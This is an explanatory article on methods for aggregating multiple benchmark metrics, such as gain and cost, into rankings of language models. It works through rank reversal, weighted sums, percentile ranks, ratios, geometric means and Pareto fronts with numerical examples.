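Suppose a team ranks the August candidates by min-max scaling with equal weights. Gain runs from 4.28 to 12.19, a range of 7.91 points, and cost from $0.04 to $3.31, a range of $3.27. Claude Opus 5 (High) has the highest gain, so its gain score is 1. Its cost score is (3.31 − 1.78) / 3.27 = 0.468, and its total is (1 + 0.468) / 2 = 0.734, the best in the table. Qwen3.8 Max scores (7.61 − 4.28) / 7.91 = 0.421 for gain and (3.31 − 0.38) / 3.27 = 0.896 for cost. Its total is 0.659, which puts it fifth.

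When the team removes Claude Opus 5 (Max), Claude Opus 5 (High) and Qwen3.8 Max swap places, even though the winner dominates the removed model and its removal ought to change nothing. Claude Opus 5 (Max) was the most expensive candidate, so without it the cost scale ends at $2.18 and the range shrinks to $2.14. The cost score of Claude Opus 5 (High) falls to (2.18 − 1.78) / 2.14 = 0.187, while that of Qwen3.8 Max falls only to (2.18 − 0.38) / 2.14 = 0.841.

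| Candidate | Gain score | Cost score, all 16 | Total, all 16 | Cost score without Claude Opus 5 (Max) | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1.000 | 0.468 | **0.734** | 0.187 | 0.593 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 0.832 | 0.590 | 0.711 | 0.374 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 0.695 | 0.673 | 0.684 | 0.500 | 0.598 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.661 | 0.000 | 0.489 |
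| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.421 | 0.896 | 0.659 | 0.841 | **0.631** |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | 0.311 | 0.948 | 0.630 | 0.921 | 0.616 |

The weights were equal both times, and no gain or price changed. A one-dollar difference in price covered 0.31 of the cost scale before the removal and 0.47 after it, so price counted for more.

If the team removes all seven dominated candidates before scaling, Claude Opus 5 (High) becomes the most expensive one left and gets 0 for cost. Its total is 0.500, which ties it for last place with GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh). With equal weights, the candidates at the two ends of a two-metric Pareto front always get exactly 0.5, however good they are, because each is the best on one metric and the worst on the other.

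z-scores don't prevent the swap. If the team adds the z-scores for gain and for low cost, Claude Opus 5 (High) leads the full table with 0.73 and Qwen3.8 Max has 0.44. Without Claude Opus 5 (Max), Qwen3.8 Max leads with 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 (High) has 0.29.

Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*. It violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that the order of two candidates not depend on which others are in the list. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, looked for related faults in 27 examples from published work on multi-criteria decisions. When they made each losing option slightly worse, the winner stayed the same in 26 examples. This test is milder than removing a candidate, because it limits how far each option can fall. When they ranked the options two at a time, the results contradicted each other in 4 examples, for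 instance by forming a cycle, and in 13 the order rebuilt from the pairs differed from the original.

Min-max scaling works badly when candidates are compared in pairs, because the better one on each metric gets 1 and the other gets 0. With equal weights, all 106 pairs in the August table where neither candidate dominates would tie at 0.5.

Cabral and colleagues report that some people think a reliable method should never produce a reversal, while others think decision aids don't uncover a pre-existing true ranking, so some instability is natural. The second view is reasonable when candidates are nearly tied. It is a weak defence of the August reversal, in which the first-placed model fell to fifth because a worse version of it was removed from the table.

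### Fixed scale ends

The chooser can prevent this kind of reversal by setting the ends of each scale without looking at the candidates. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) recommends such absolute reference values because several popular methods rescale every score whenever an option is added or removed. The TOPSIS method ranks options by their closeness to an ideal option and distance from a worst one. According to *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026), researchers stabilised it in a similar way, by adding a fictitious best and a fictitious worst option to every table.

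Someone still has to choose the ends of each scale. If gain runs from 0% to 15% and cost from $0 to $4, Qwen3.8 Max comes first with 0.706, and Claude Opus 5 (High) scores 0.684. If cost runs from $0 to $10 instead, Claude Opus 5 (High) comes first with 0.817, and Qwen3.8 Max scores 0.735. Removing Claude Opus 5 (Max) changes neither result. The choice between $4 and $10 therefore decides which model comes first, and a reader told only that the metrics have "equal weights" would not know this.

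Some metrics have natural endpoints, such as chance and 100% on a multiple-choice test, but even these can be wrong. Open LLM Leaderboard user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that Hugging Face assumed ten answer options for every question, while about 17% of the questions had between three and nine. The chance score must therefore be between 10.2% and 14%, not 10%. The maintainers agreed that ten didn't fit every question and said they had chosen it for consistency. They liked the suggestion to normalise each group of questions by its own number of options, but later closed the discussion because nobody had continued it.

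Cost can't go below zero, but it has no natural maximum. Three months after the August table, Arena's *Coding Index* included a model at $33.11 per task. On a scale where $0 scores 1 and $10 scores 0, that model scores −2.31, unless the chooser cuts scores off at zero and treats it like a $10 model. Metrics without natural limits need a convention, such as the fixed scale that Artificial Analysis uses for an Elo rating (a strength score from head-to-head comparisons) in its index.

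### Percentile ranks with a weighted norm

COPA, the method of Javaloy and colleagues, avoids choosing scale ends by using percentile ranks. Their argument is that metrics become comparable once each has the same distribution, and replacing values by ranks spreads any metric evenly between 0 and 1. The method has two steps:

1. For model i and metric k, compute u_k(i), the share of models that are better than i on that metric. A value of 0.10 means that 10% are better.
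2. Compute score(i) = (Σ_k (w_k × u_k(i))^p)^(1/p), where the weights w_k add up to 1, and pick the model with the lowest score.

With weights of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on emissions, being in the top 25% for accuracy counts the same as being in the top 75% for emissions. The parameter p controls how much one bad result affects the score. At p = 1 the score is a weighted average of ranks, so a strong result on one metric can make up for a weak result on another. As p grows, the worst weighted rank matters more, and at p = ∞ only that rank matters.

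For any finite p and positive weights, the top-ranked model is on the Pareto front, but with p = 1 some models on the front can't be ranked first whatever the weights. On an artificial front with two metrics, p = 1 selected almost only the models at the extremes. With p = ∞, any model on the front can be ranked first under some choice of weights, but a tie can also put a model first that is worse than a rival on some metrics and better on none.

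If the table is a sample from a larger population, a model's percentile is an estimate with variance u(1 − u)/N, which is largest for a model in the middle. The standard deviation there is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,148 models, and would be 12.5 with the sixteen in the August table.

### What COPA changes in practice

The main test uses the 2,148 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. To compare COPA with older methods, Javaloy and colleagues reduced the seven metrics to two, average benchmark score and carbon dioxide emissions, and weighted them equally. Simple additive weighting (SAW) compares each value with the best one as a ratio and averages the ratios. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) scores the models on each metric by comparing them all in pairs, then takes a weighted sum of the scores.

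| Method | Base model of the pick | Average score | Position on score | Emissions | Position on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | top 0.9% | 3.53 kg | top 86.8% |
| SAW | GPT-2 | 6.0 | top 90.9% | 0.04 kg | top 0.05% |
| AHP | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | top 7.2% | 0.62 kg | top 20.9% |
| COPA (p = ∞) | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | top 17.3% | 0.60 kg | top 18.2% |

The plain sum mostly ignores emissions because scores differ by tens of points and emissions usually by a few kilograms. SAW goes to the other extreme and lets emissions dominate, because Qwen2.5-32B emits 90 times as much as GPT-2 but scores only about 7 times as high. AHP finds a balanced model here, but Javaloy and colleagues object that it reaches only a few models on the front however the user varies the weights.

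With all seven metrics and half the weight on emissions, COPA selects a version of Phi-3-mini with an average score of 27.2 and emissions of 0.47 kg. The six benchmarks split the other half equally, so each gets one twelfth. Under COPA's interpretation of weights, ranking in the top 9% on emissions then counts as much as ranking in the top 54% on any single benchmark. A user who meant "performance and emissions matter equally" might not expect that.

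Javaloy and colleagues also trained 240 face-photo classifiers with different fairness settings and looked for trade-offs with accuracy. They measured fairness as equal opportunity, meaning a small difference in true positive rate between groups. With relative differences, 50 weightings selected only the two extreme models, whereas the models selected with COPA were spread along the front. Min-max scaling and AHP also did reasonably well. COPA can be combined with limits, such as an accuracy above 0.845 and an unfairness below 0.02. Models that fail these limits are still included when computing the percentiles, so the limits don't change the scale.

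A study of multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, shows a clear failure of the ordinary average. It compared 14 training methods on five tasks using images of two digits. Three were classification tasks, such as naming the left digit, and the other two required predicting a number, either the sum of the digits or the density of active pixels. Researchers often average each method's relative difference from a reference, which here was a network trained on one task. The reference had almost no error on pixel density, so even tiny errors by other methods became huge relative differences. For example, if the reference's error is 0.0001 and a method's is 0.0005, the relative difference is 400%, while a drop in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85 is under 6%.

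As a result, the average ranked all 14 methods exactly as the density task alone did. MGDA-UB came third, although it was last under COPA for every value of p tested. GradDrop, first under COPA, came sixth. Javaloy and Valera knew of the problem when they first published these results in 2022, and reported density separately.

An average can also mislead when every metric is an accuracy. In domain generalisation, researchers train a classifier on some kinds of images and test it on others. Two of the methods compared, Mixup and HGP, had these accuracies on four test sets:

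| Test set | Lowest to highest accuracy of all methods | Mixup | HGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 76.3 to 79.3 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| PACS | 78.8 to 84.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| OfficeHome | 60.2 to 68.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DomainNet | 23.4 to 41.4 | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| Plain average | | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Average after min-max scaling | | 71.5 | 64.1 |

HGP wins on the plain average because of its 2.6-point lead on DomainNet, where accuracies vary most. Mixup wins after min-max scaling and under COPA for every p. Javaloy and colleagues take this as evidence against the plain average. This evidence is less convincing than the pixel-density case because all four columns are in the same unit, and someone who wants as many correct answers as possible across four equally important domains should prefer HGP. Min-max scaling makes a point on VLC worth six times a point on DomainNet only because the methods differed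 less on VLC.

### The cost of keeping only ranks

Percentile ranks discard the size of differences. In the leaderboard example, AHP selects Falcon3-7B, which scores 5.6 points higher than COPA's choice, Qwen2.5-7B, but emits 0.02 kg (about 3%) more. Most buyers would probably accept that trade-off. COPA at p = ∞ selects Qwen2.5-7B because its two percentile ranks, 17.3% and 18.2%, are more even than Falcon3-7B's 7.2% and 20.9%. Many models emit between 0.60 and 0.62 kg, so a trivial difference in emissions moves a model several percentage points in the ranking.

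COPA gives a similar result on the August table. With equal weights and p = ∞, it picks GPT 5.5 (High), which is eighth-best on gain and seventh-cheapest. It costs 36 cents more than Qwen3.8 Max for 0.12 points more gain. In the method's favour, removing Claude Opus 5 (Max) doesn't change the pick, because the removal moves each remaining candidate by at most one place per metric.

A model's percentile rank also depends on the other models in the population, so "top 18%" describes them as much as the chosen model. According to Hugging Face, users of the first Open LLM Leaderboard sometimes submitted many variants of a model at once, and a batch of near-copies shifts every other model's percentile. Under rank-based rules, adding a model can also reverse the order of two others. On DecodingTrust, a leaderboard of 55 language models with eight trustworthiness metrics, replacing the hand-made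 normalisations with percentile ranks moved some models by about ten places, although both rankings used a plain average. No model did well on all eight metrics. The most even one ranked 22nd on its worst metric, and the next two ranked 40th on theirs.

A rank also can't show whether a value has crossed an important threshold, such as an error rate low enough to make human checks unnecessary. Javaloy and colleagues therefore advise users to look at the original values before making a final decision.

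## Weighted sums, ratios and their hidden exchange rates

Most rankings add the metrics up once they are on a common scale. A *weighted sum* multiplies a candidate's score on each metric by a weight and adds the products:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights, which usually add up to 1 and look like a list of priorities, set the rate at which the sum trades one metric for another. Suppose a candidate loses Δ₁ on metric 1 and gains Δ₂ on metric 2. Its total stays the same if w₂Δ₂ = w₁Δ₁, so Δ₂ = (w₁/w₂) × Δ₁. The ratio w₁/w₂ is the *exchange rate*, the number of units of metric 2 that make up for losing one unit of metric 1. It is the same for every candidate, whether its scores are high or low.

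Rescaling the metrics changes the exchange rate between them. After dividing each metric by the length of its scale, R, one unit of metric 1 is worth (w₁/R₁) / (w₂/R₂) units of metric 2. With equal weights and a gain scale from 0% to 15%, a dollar is worth 15/4 = 3.75 percentage points of gain if the cost scale runs from $0 to $4, and 15/10 = 1.5 points if it runs from $0 to $10.

On the August table, the exchange rate alone determines the winner:

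| Value of one dollar, in points of gain | Winner under a weighted sum |
|---|---|
| below 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 (High) |
| 3.27 to 5.12 | Qwen3.8 Max |
| 5.12 to 14.47 | GLM 5.2 (Max) |
| above 14.47 | GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) |

This explains why equal weights put Qwen3.8 Max first with the $4 scale and Claude Opus 5 (High) first with the $10 scale, and why the ranking reversed under min-max scaling. With all sixteen candidates, gain spans 7.91 points and cost spans $3.27, so a dollar is worth 2.42 points. Removing Claude Opus 5 (Max), a losing candidate, narrows the cost range to $2.14 and raises the value of a dollar by about half, to 3.70 points, which is above the threshold of 3.27 points per dollar.

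### Exchange rates in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted sum of results from nine tests. Version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA, office workflows | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf, questions about long professional documents | 5% |
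| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, the 40 hardest of its problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy on factual questions | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 5% |
| General | HLE-Diamond, expert questions from many fields | 10% |

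The non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the hallucination rate. Accuracy has twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate, so one more percentage point of accuracy makes up for two more points of hallucination. For example, a model with 50% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate scores the same as one with 55% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate. Someone who plans to use the model to look up drug doses would probably prefer the first.

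The weight also limits how many points a model can lose for a failing. A model that broke a guardrail in every AutomationBench-AA task would lose at most 5 index points, and so would a model with the worst possible hallucination rate. Five points can still change the order at the top, since first and second place were four points apart on an earlier version of the index in June 2026.

The exchange rate for AA-Briefcase is harder to see because the result is an Elo rating. The index converts the rating to a score with the formula clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000), which gives 0 at a rating of 500 or below and 1 at 2500 or above. Within that range, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 5 points out of 100 to the score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so a model needs 7.5 more points there for the same effect, which means 75 more correct answers out of 1,000.

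The 2000 in that formula affects the result as much as the 15% does. If it were 1000, 100 Elo points would equal 15 points on HLE-Diamond, with no change to the published weights. The fixed scale avoids the reversals that min-max scaling causes, but Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change the scale as models improve, and each change would alter the exchange rate.

The weights also change between versions. In version 4.1, announced in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Humanity's Last Exam (the predecessor of HLE-Diamond) a weight of 12% and CritPt 6%, so one point on Humanity's Last Exam was worth two on CritPt. In version 5.0.1 the two tests have equal weights, although their content has also changed. Accuracy still has twice the weight of non-hallucination, as it did in June (8% and 4%).

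Artificial Analysis defends its single number as a useful synthesis. The company concedes that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that no existing metric compares language models better. This defense has some merit, since few readers can weigh ten metrics for dozens of models, and anyone who dislikes the published weights can recompute the index with others. But equal category weights are still a choice, and they make science a quarter of the ranking even for a software company that never asks a model about science.

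The index excludes cost, which Artificial Analysis reports beside it as the total cost of running the tests divided by the number of tasks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 (max) scored 56 at $1.78 per task, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) 55 at $0.99, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) 44 at $0.04. Going from 44 to 55 added 95 cents per task, and going from 55 to 56 added another 79 cents. Readers can decide whether the last point is worth the extra 79 cents, which they could not do if the index had already subtracted cost. The index and the average cost describe different mixes of work, though, because the index weights each test by its percentage and the average cost weights each task equally.

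### Why a weighted sum can't pick every model on the front

The August candidates can be plotted with cost on the horizontal axis and gain on the vertical axis. If a dollar is worth μ points, all positions with the same score, gain − μ × cost, lie on a straight line that rises μ points per dollar, and higher lines have higher scores. A ruler held at that slope above all the candidates and slid down touches the winner first. Changing μ changes the ruler's slope, so it may touch a different candidate first.

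If a string were stretched tightly over the points on a plot of gain against dollars, from the cheapest model to the one with the highest gain, a weighted sum could rank first only the models at the string's ends and bends. In Arena's published figures, those are GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), GLM 5.2 (Max), Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5 (High). The other five models on the Pareto front lie below the string, so no weighting of gain and dollars ranks them first. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for exploring trade-offs, calls points that a weighted sum can reach *supported* and the rest *unsupported*.

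GPT 5.5 (xHigh), with a gain of 8.90% at $0.97, is an example of an unsupported model. Imagine sending 58% of tasks to Qwen3.8 Max and 42% to Claude Opus 5 (High). The average cost is the same $0.97, and the average gain is 9.54%. The mixture's weighted sum is the average of the two models' weighted sums, and it is higher than that of GPT 5.5 (xHigh) at any positive weight on gain. At least one of the two models must therefore score higher too. (Arena's costs are medians, which don't average exactly, so a real mixture would cost a somewhat different amount.)

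*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on computing good shapes for mechanical parts, gives the general result as two theorems. If all weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always on the front. Conversely, every point on the front wins under some weighting if the front bulges outwards everywhere, meaning that mixtures of options never beat the options themselves. Real problems often don't meet this condition, and a list of separate models rarely does. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces this limitation to papers from 1985 and 1997.

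If the front curves inwards along its whole length, a weighted sum can select only its two ends. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) considers weighted sums problematic when the shape of the front is not known beforehand, because they tend to select extreme options. This happens in the August table if cost is on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of the price counts the same. Seven of the nine models then lie below the straight line joining the other two, Claude Opus 5 (High) and GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh). No weighting selects any of the seven, although Opus costs 44 times as much as Luna. Opus wins if a doubling is worth less than 1.44 points of gain, and Luna wins if it is worth more.

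Whether this is a defect depends on the buyer. If every dollar has the same value, as for a company that runs many tasks out of a large budget, the five unsupported models are never the best purchase, and the weighted sum is right to exclude them. If the buyer would rather avoid both a weak model and an expensive one, an unsupported model can be the best choice, but no choice of weights will rank it first.

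A very small difference can also decide whether a model is supported. GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) lies 0.02 points of gain below the string. If it cost $1.37 instead of $1.38, some weightings would rank it first. A list of the models that can rank first is therefore about as uncertain as the measurements behind it.

### Gain per dollar

Dividing quality by cost leaves no weights to adjust, so the ranking is fixed. On the August table, gain per dollar is 107 for GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), 32 for GLM 5.2 (Max), 28 for the dominated Grok 4.5 and 20 for Qwen3.8 Max. Claude Opus 5 (High) comes fourteenth with 6.8.

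A ratio still has an exchange rate, which differs between candidates. To keep gain/cost constant, gain must rise in proportion to cost, so each extra dollar must add as many points of gain as the candidate's own ratio. For GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), that is 107 points per dollar. A model costing $0.21 would need a gain of 22.5% to tie with it, but the highest gain in the table is 12.19%. In effect, the ratio ranks an extremely cheap model first unless it is also very bad.

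The ratio also depends on where zero is, and Arena's 0% shifts with its pool of models. If every gain fell by 4 points, GLM 5.2 (Max) would rank first with 13.0 and GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) would drop to 7.0. If gains fell by 5 points, GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) would have a negative gain and come last with −18. When two models have the same negative gain, the ratio ranks the more expensive one higher. A weighted sum has neither problem, since subtracting the same amount from every gain leaves the order unchanged.

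Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, used a ratio on real measurements. The study compared small language models trained for one task, such as DistilBERT, with prompts to two large models of an older generation, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them had to sort texts into fixed categories. The ranking rule was:

U = (F1 / cost) × exp(−latency / τ)

Here F1 measures correctness, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms, latency is the median response time, and τ is the delay the application tolerates. DistilBERT ranked first on all four datasets at all three values of τ (250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds), even on IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, where its F1 of 92.7 was the lowest of the seven options and the highest was 96.5.

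On a million IMDB reviews, RoBERTa, another small model, would make about 21,000 fewer errors than DistilBERT and cost $20.54 more, or roughly a tenth of a cent per avoided error. If each error costs the company one cent, the total cost, including errors, is about $549 with RoBERTa and $738 with DistilBERT. The ratio still ranks RoBERTa third, partly because it responds more slowly (622 milliseconds against 235). It would also rank third on F1 per dollar alone.

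Valdes Gonzalez defends the ratio on the grounds that the coefficients of a weighted sum are arbitrary and obscure trade-offs, while a ratio gives the same order in any currency. The second point is correct. But taking logarithms turns the rule into a weighted sum:

ln U = ln F1 − ln cost − latency / τ

The weights on ln F1 and ln cost are fixed at 1, so a 1% higher F1 makes up for a 1% higher cost. On IMDB, the best F1 is 4% higher than the worst, while the highest cost is 170 times the lowest, so cost largely decides the order. With τ at 500 milliseconds, an extra 5 milliseconds of latency counts the same as a 1% higher cost.

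On the other three datasets, the best small model matched or beat both large models on F1 and was far cheaper, so the study's broader conclusion that small trained models suit this kind of work doesn't depend on the ratio there. Valdes Gonzalez also plots Pareto fronts and reserves the ratio for cases that need a single decision.

### Geometric means

Other rules vary the exchange rate so that a very bad result on one metric is hard to make up for. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, review such rules for ranking countries. In their example, one country scores 0.5 on both of two indicators, and another scores 1.0 and 0.0. An ordinary average gives both countries 0.5. A *geometric mean*, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.

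For a whole family of averages, the review gives the exchange rate as

(w_j / w_k) × (x_k / x_j)^(1−p)

This is the amount of metric k that makes up for losing one unit of metric j. With p = 1 the formula describes the ordinary average, and the second factor disappears. With p = 0 it describes the geometric mean. Under the geometric mean with equal weights, a model that scores 0.3 on metric j and 0.9 on metric k must gain three times as much on k to make up for a small loss on j. Under the ordinary average, an equal gain is enough. As p falls towards minus infinity, the rule approaches the minimum, where only the worst score counts and gains on other metrics cannot make up for it.

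On the August table, with gain on the scale from 0% to 15% and cost on the scale from $0 to $4, the geometric mean ranks GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) first with 0.689, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (High) with 0.686 and Qwen3.8 Max with 0.678. No weighted sum of the two scaled metrics can put either of the first two on top. The geometric mean can because it gives the same ranking as a weighted sum of their logarithms, and taking logarithms changes the shape of the front. With these scales, changing the weights in the geometric mean can put any of six of the nine models first.

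Min-max scaling gives the worst candidate on any metric a 0 on that metric, which makes its geometric mean 0 as well. GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), which is on the Pareto front, would therefore tie for last place with Claude Opus 5 (Max), which two models dominate. da Silva Vieira and colleagues find the same effect in their data, where a country with the worst environmental results and one with the worst social results both scored zero. They advise setting any such veto explicitly rather than leaving it to the scaling.

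### The worst weighted shortfall

The weighted Tchebycheff rule, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, can reach every model on the front. It starts from an ideal point that is better than every candidate on every metric, for example a gain of 13% at no cost. It then works in three steps:

1. For each candidate and metric, compute the shortfall from the ideal.
2. Multiply each shortfall by the metric's weight and keep only the largest product.
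3. Choose the candidate whose largest product is smallest.

If a dollar counts as 5 points, GPT 5.5 (xHigh) has shortfalls of 4.10 points for gain and 5 × 0.97 = 4.85 points for cost. Its score is the larger of the two, 4.85, which is the lowest in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 (High) scores 5.55 because of its cost, and Qwen3.8 Max scores 5.39 because of its gain. The weighted sum ranked Qwen3.8 Max first at the same 5 points per dollar.

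Every model on the front can be reached by setting each weight to 1 divided by that model's shortfall on the metric. Its weighted shortfalls are then all exactly 1, and so is its score. A rival would have to be better on every metric to score below 1, and no such rival exists because it would dominate a model on the front. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses this property to trace whole fronts that a weighted sum would leave incomplete.

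When two models tie, the rule can return a dominated option, as *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) warns. A model with a gain of 12% at $0.97 would be clearly better than GPT 5.5 (xHigh), but both would score 4.85 because only the cost shortfall counts. The usual remedy is to add a small fraction of the summed shortfalls, which breaks the tie in favour of the better model. COPA with p = ∞ applies the same kind of rule to percentile ranks and has the same weakness.

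The ranking also depends on the ideal point. If the ideal gain is 15% instead of 13%, every model's gain shortfall grows by two points and Claude Opus 4.8 (High) ranks first.

| Rule, applied to the August table | Winner | Value of one dollar at the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 5 points per dollar | Qwen3.8 Max | 5 points |
| Gain per dollar | GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | 107 points |
| Geometric mean, scales of 15% and $4 | GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 4.1 points |
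| Worst weighted shortfall, 5 points per dollar, ideal of 13% at $0 | GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | No gain makes up for a higher cost |

### How much the weights matter in practice

Benchmark designers often check whether other weights would have changed their ranking. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven language models run a simulated online clothing shop. The score is 0.7 × business results + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity, where reliability covers prompt shipping and returns, and continuity is the share of working periods the agent attended. The researchers also ranked the models with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and by business results alone. The only change was that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, fifth and sixth, swapped places when reliability counted for more.

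The published component scores show why the ranking changed so little. All seven models scored 1.000 on continuity, so its 10% weight had no effect on their order. On both of the other components, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Claude Opus 4.8, which beat Claude Fable 5, which beat Qwen3.8-Max, so no positive weights could reorder those four. Of the 21 pairs of models, only Gemini and GPT ranked in a different order on different components. This stability comes from these models' scores and may not hold for a different set of models.

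It also doesn't extend to the comparison with people. Human experts scored 0.708 overall and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.700, and Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that the humans outscored every model. The humans were ahead on reliability (0.944 against 0.852) but slightly behind on business results (0.599 against 0.614). With the weight on continuity left at 0.1, DeepSeek takes the lead when the weight on reliability falls below about 0.13.

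Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had four models take part in psychology experiments through a web browser. Their score gives 15% to finishing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to showing the same behavioural patterns as people. The models ranked in the same order under all four weightings they tried, including one that counted only the behavioural patterns. When they averaged only over sessions with enough data to test those patterns, second and third place swapped under the patterns-only weighting.

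The choice of sessions made a bigger difference than the weights. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.4 and came last over all 100 of its sessions, but scored 48.3 and came third over the 41 that had enough data. Varying only the weights would not have revealed this.

*Dual Exam* (2026) gives a case where weights matter a lot. It tests agents on 1,088 items in four domains, and its main index counts every item equally. The weights therefore follow from how many items each domain happens to have: 48% for physical tasks, 23% for digital, 18% for social and 10% for scientific. Navigation alone has 282 items and mathematics and computation 15, so a point on navigation is worth almost 19 points on mathematics. The paper notes that the weights reflect item counts and not importance. When each domain counts for a quarter instead, most of the leading models change places:

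| Model | Rank, every item equal | Rank, every domain equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 1 | 1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 2 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was second on the scientific tasks and far ahead on one group of social tasks, but poor at navigation. GPT 6 Astra kept first place because its lead was large. Only 2.4 points separated second place from sixth on the main index, so the order of those models could easily change.

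da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods of combining indicators, which also differ in their formulas and scaling. They applied them to ten fictitious countries with five indicators. Of the 16 alternatives to the plain average, 13 produced rankings that correlated with it at 0.88 to 0.99. Two of the three exceptions derive their weights from the data. The countries whose positions varied most were the two with unbalanced profiles, one with the worst environmental results and one with the worst social results. Even without the two data-driven methods, these ranged from sixth to tenth and from fifth to tenth.

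An invented dataset of ten countries is weak evidence about how often methods agree. The finding about unbalanced profiles is more useful because there is a clear reason for it. The weights have little effect on the order when the metrics mostly rank models the same way, as in StoreBench, but they determine most of it when the metrics don't. In most pairs in the August table, the model with the higher gain also costs more. A stable ranking on several kinds of performance therefore shouldn't reassure a buyer who is choosing between performance and price.

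### Testing with random weights

Checking two or three alternative weightings can easily miss the ones that would change the ranking. A more thorough test is to draw the weights at random many times, recompute the ranking each time, and record how often each model takes each position. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* used this kind of test.

With two metrics, the result can be calculated directly. Suppose the weight on gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rest goes to cost. On the August table, with the gain scale from 0% to 15%, the shares of first places are:

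| Candidate | Cost scale $0 to $4 | Cost scale $0 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 47% | 69% |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | 22% | 13% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 11% | 9% |
| All others | 0% | 0% |

The draws are random, but the choice of cost scale still affects the result. A longer scale makes each dollar count less in every draw, which favours Claude Opus 5 (High). The 47% is a share of an arbitrary range of weights, not the probability that this model is the right choice.

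Counting only first places also has the limits of the weighted sum. GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) never comes first, but with the $4 scale it comes second in about 20% of draws. A table of all positions would show these second places, while a table of winners gives the model the same 0% as Grok 4.5.

The test is more informative if the buyer can narrow the range of exchange rates. If a dollar is worth between two and four points of gain, only Claude Opus 5 (High) and Qwen3.8 Max can win, and which one wins depends on whether a dollar is worth more than 3.27 points.

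## Choosing from the Pareto front

A buyer who can't say how many points of gain a dollar is worth can skip the single score and choose directly from the Pareto front. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes computing this front as the typical way to compare language models on error rate and cost. A candidate can also be a system of several models, such as a cascade, in which a small model handles the requests it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one. Each confidence threshold gives the cascade a different cost and error rate, so each is a separate candidate. Shan and colleagues propose that leaderboards such as Arena's report the undominated set instead of one ranking.

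### Building the front

With two metrics, finding the front takes two steps:

1. Sort the candidates from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the one with the higher gain first.
2. Go down the list and keep each candidate whose gain is higher than that of everything before it.

In the August table, the list starts with GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), with a gain of 4.28%, and GLM 5.2 (Max), with 6.74%, and both stay. Grok 4.5 comes next and is removed because its 6.19% is not a new best. Qwen3.8 Max stays with 7.61%, GPT 5.5 is removed with 6.35%, and continuing down the list leaves nine models. The method works because every earlier model is at least as cheap, so a model is undominated only if its gain is higher than all of theirs.

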